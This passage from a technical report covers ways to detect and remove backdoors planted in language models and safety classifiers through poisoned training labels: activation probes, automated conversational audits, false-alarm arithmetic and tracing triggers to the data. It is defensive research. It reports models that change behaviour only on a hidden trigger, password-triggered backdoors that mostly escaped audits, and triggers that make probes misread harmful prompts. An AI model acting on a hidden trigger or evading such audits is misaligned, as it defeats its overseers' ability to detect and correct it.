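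Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. To do this, the attacker must control the training process or the finished weights, which someone who can only change labels does not. The method is therefore better suited to a team that trains its own classifier on suspect labels than to one that downloads a finished model. Such a team also has the base model and can train the clean models it needs on trusted data, which can be for a different task.

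### Probing the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes in a model's internal activations. To build one, a team collects two kinds of prompt, for example with and without a trigger, and records the activations h at one layer for each prompt. The team then finds weights w such that w·h is usually higher for one kind than for the other. It can then use the probe to score every new prompt while the model is in use.

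Probes can work very well when the team already has triggered prompts. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which SAFER also applied to preference data, to break the models' activations into features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but didn't necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change of language.

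A team that doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts on which to train a probe. It could instead train a probe to recognise harmful queries, but the trigger may cause the probe to misclassify them, just as it does the model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that harmful prompts with a trigger produced activations much like those of harmless prompts. A probe on a separate model that wasn't trained on the poisoned data would avoid this problem, but it would be a second classifier rather than a test of the trained model.

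### Automated behavioural audits

An auditor can also test a model through conversation. Draganov and colleagues tried three ways of doing this on the models from their *Phantom Transfer* experiments. In the first, a program called Petri has one LLM question the suspect model over several turns while another LLM scores the conversation. In the second, the auditor writes the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model finish it. In the third, the auditor asks direct questions such as "What's your favorite thing?" For the last two, GPT-5 judged whether the responses seemed abnormal.

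The ordinary poisoned models favoured Ronald Reagan all the time. The version with a trigger was meant to make a model favour Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan. The ranges in the table cover four models, except those for unfinished answers, which cover two.

| Audit | Ordinary poisoned models | Clean model in the same test | Models with a password | Clean model in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
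| Petri, "needs attention" score out of 10 | 6.2–7.8 | 6.4 | 6.2–7.8 | 6.4 |
| Unfinished answers, judged suspicious | 60–100% | 40% | 10–50% | 40% |
| Direct questions, judged suspicious | 100% | 30% | 0–80% | 10% |

Direct questions worked best on the ordinary poisoned models, though the judge also suspected the clean model 30% of the time. Petri's scores barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. When direct questions were put to the models with a password, the judge suspected Gemma 3 80% of the time but the other three only 0% to 20% of the time. The judge never identified a backdoor from direct questions. It identified one from unfinished answers only 10% of the time for Gemma and never for OLMo 2.

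The only clean model in these tests was a Gemma 3, so the comparison is fair only for Gemma. Direct questions still distinguished the Gemma model with a password from the clean one, by 80% to 10%. Draganov and colleagues are right that the audits were unreliable overall, but this result is more encouraging than their summary. The difference may be partly due to chance, because all the percentages are multiples of ten and probably come from about ten judgements each.

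These audits suit a chatbot with a general preference. A safety classifier that answers in one word has no such preference to ask about, so testers would have to vary the queries instead.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

In 2024, Pichler and colleagues criticised almost all backdoor defences because their developers had tested them only on backdoored models and had not reported false positive rates. A detector that flags every model would get a perfect score on such a test. The 2026 studies include clean models, but often very few.

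| Method | Backdoored models | Clean models flagged | False positive rate that the result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed responses | 36 of 41 detected | 0 of 13 | Up to 21% |
| Khilar, weights of small models | Trigger token found in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 | Up to 39% |

The last column gives the upper limit at 95% confidence, calculated with the earlier formula for planted labels, where k is now the number of clean models.

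Even a much lower rate can make a detector almost useless when backdoors are rare. Suppose that a company screens 10,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor, with a detector that catches 90% of backdoors and has a false positive rate of 5%. It will flag nine backdoored models and about 500 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. In general, if a fraction p of models have a backdoor, s is the detector's sensitivity and a is its false positive rate, the share of real alarms is

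sp / (sp + a(1 − p)).

For half of the alarms in this example to be real, the false-alarm rate a would have to be about 0.09%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, its developers would have to run it on about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms.

The same detector is much more useful to a team that already has reason to suspect poisoning. If the chance that an insider has poisoned a classifier is 10%, an alarm raises it to 67%.

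An alarm that comes with a candidate trigger is also easy to check. The team can add the phrase to a few hundred harmful queries, then repeat the test on a classifier trained without the suspect data. If the phrase causes both classifiers to misclassify the queries, it is probably an ordinary weakness. If it affects only the original classifier, the team should search the training data for the phrase.

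### From the trigger back to the labels

In the running example, a search of the 33,000 queries for the trigger would find all 32 poisoned items in seconds. Reviewers could confirm that the queries are harmful and the labels are false. The provenance log would then show where the labels came from.

The search has to allow for an incomplete trigger. Khilar recovers a single token, and the triggers that Bullwinkel and colleagues reconstructed for Llama 3.1 8B matched the real one only about 65% on average, measured by changed characters. The team should therefore search for fragments and read every query that matches. If 200 queries contain the recovered word, one person can read them in about three hours at 54 seconds each. The phrase shared by the queries with false labels should then be easy to see.

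Text that the model has memorised may be an even better lead, because it often includes complete poisoned examples. The scanner also produced one trigger that worked but looked nothing like the real one, so a text search for it would probably find nothing. In that case, or when the trigger is a topic, the team can use data attribution instead.

The team can then correct or remove the false labels and train the classifier again from the base model. Repairing the old classifier is riskier. When Khilar reset all the weights that had revealed one trigger to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The team can use the known trigger to measure the new classifier's attack success rate, and also test near-triggers in case the team missed some poisoned labels.

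If the trigger works but the team finds no matching label, the backdoor may have come from the base model or an earlier round of training. Retraining on the same base model would then leave the backdoor in place, so the team should test that model for the trigger before using it again.
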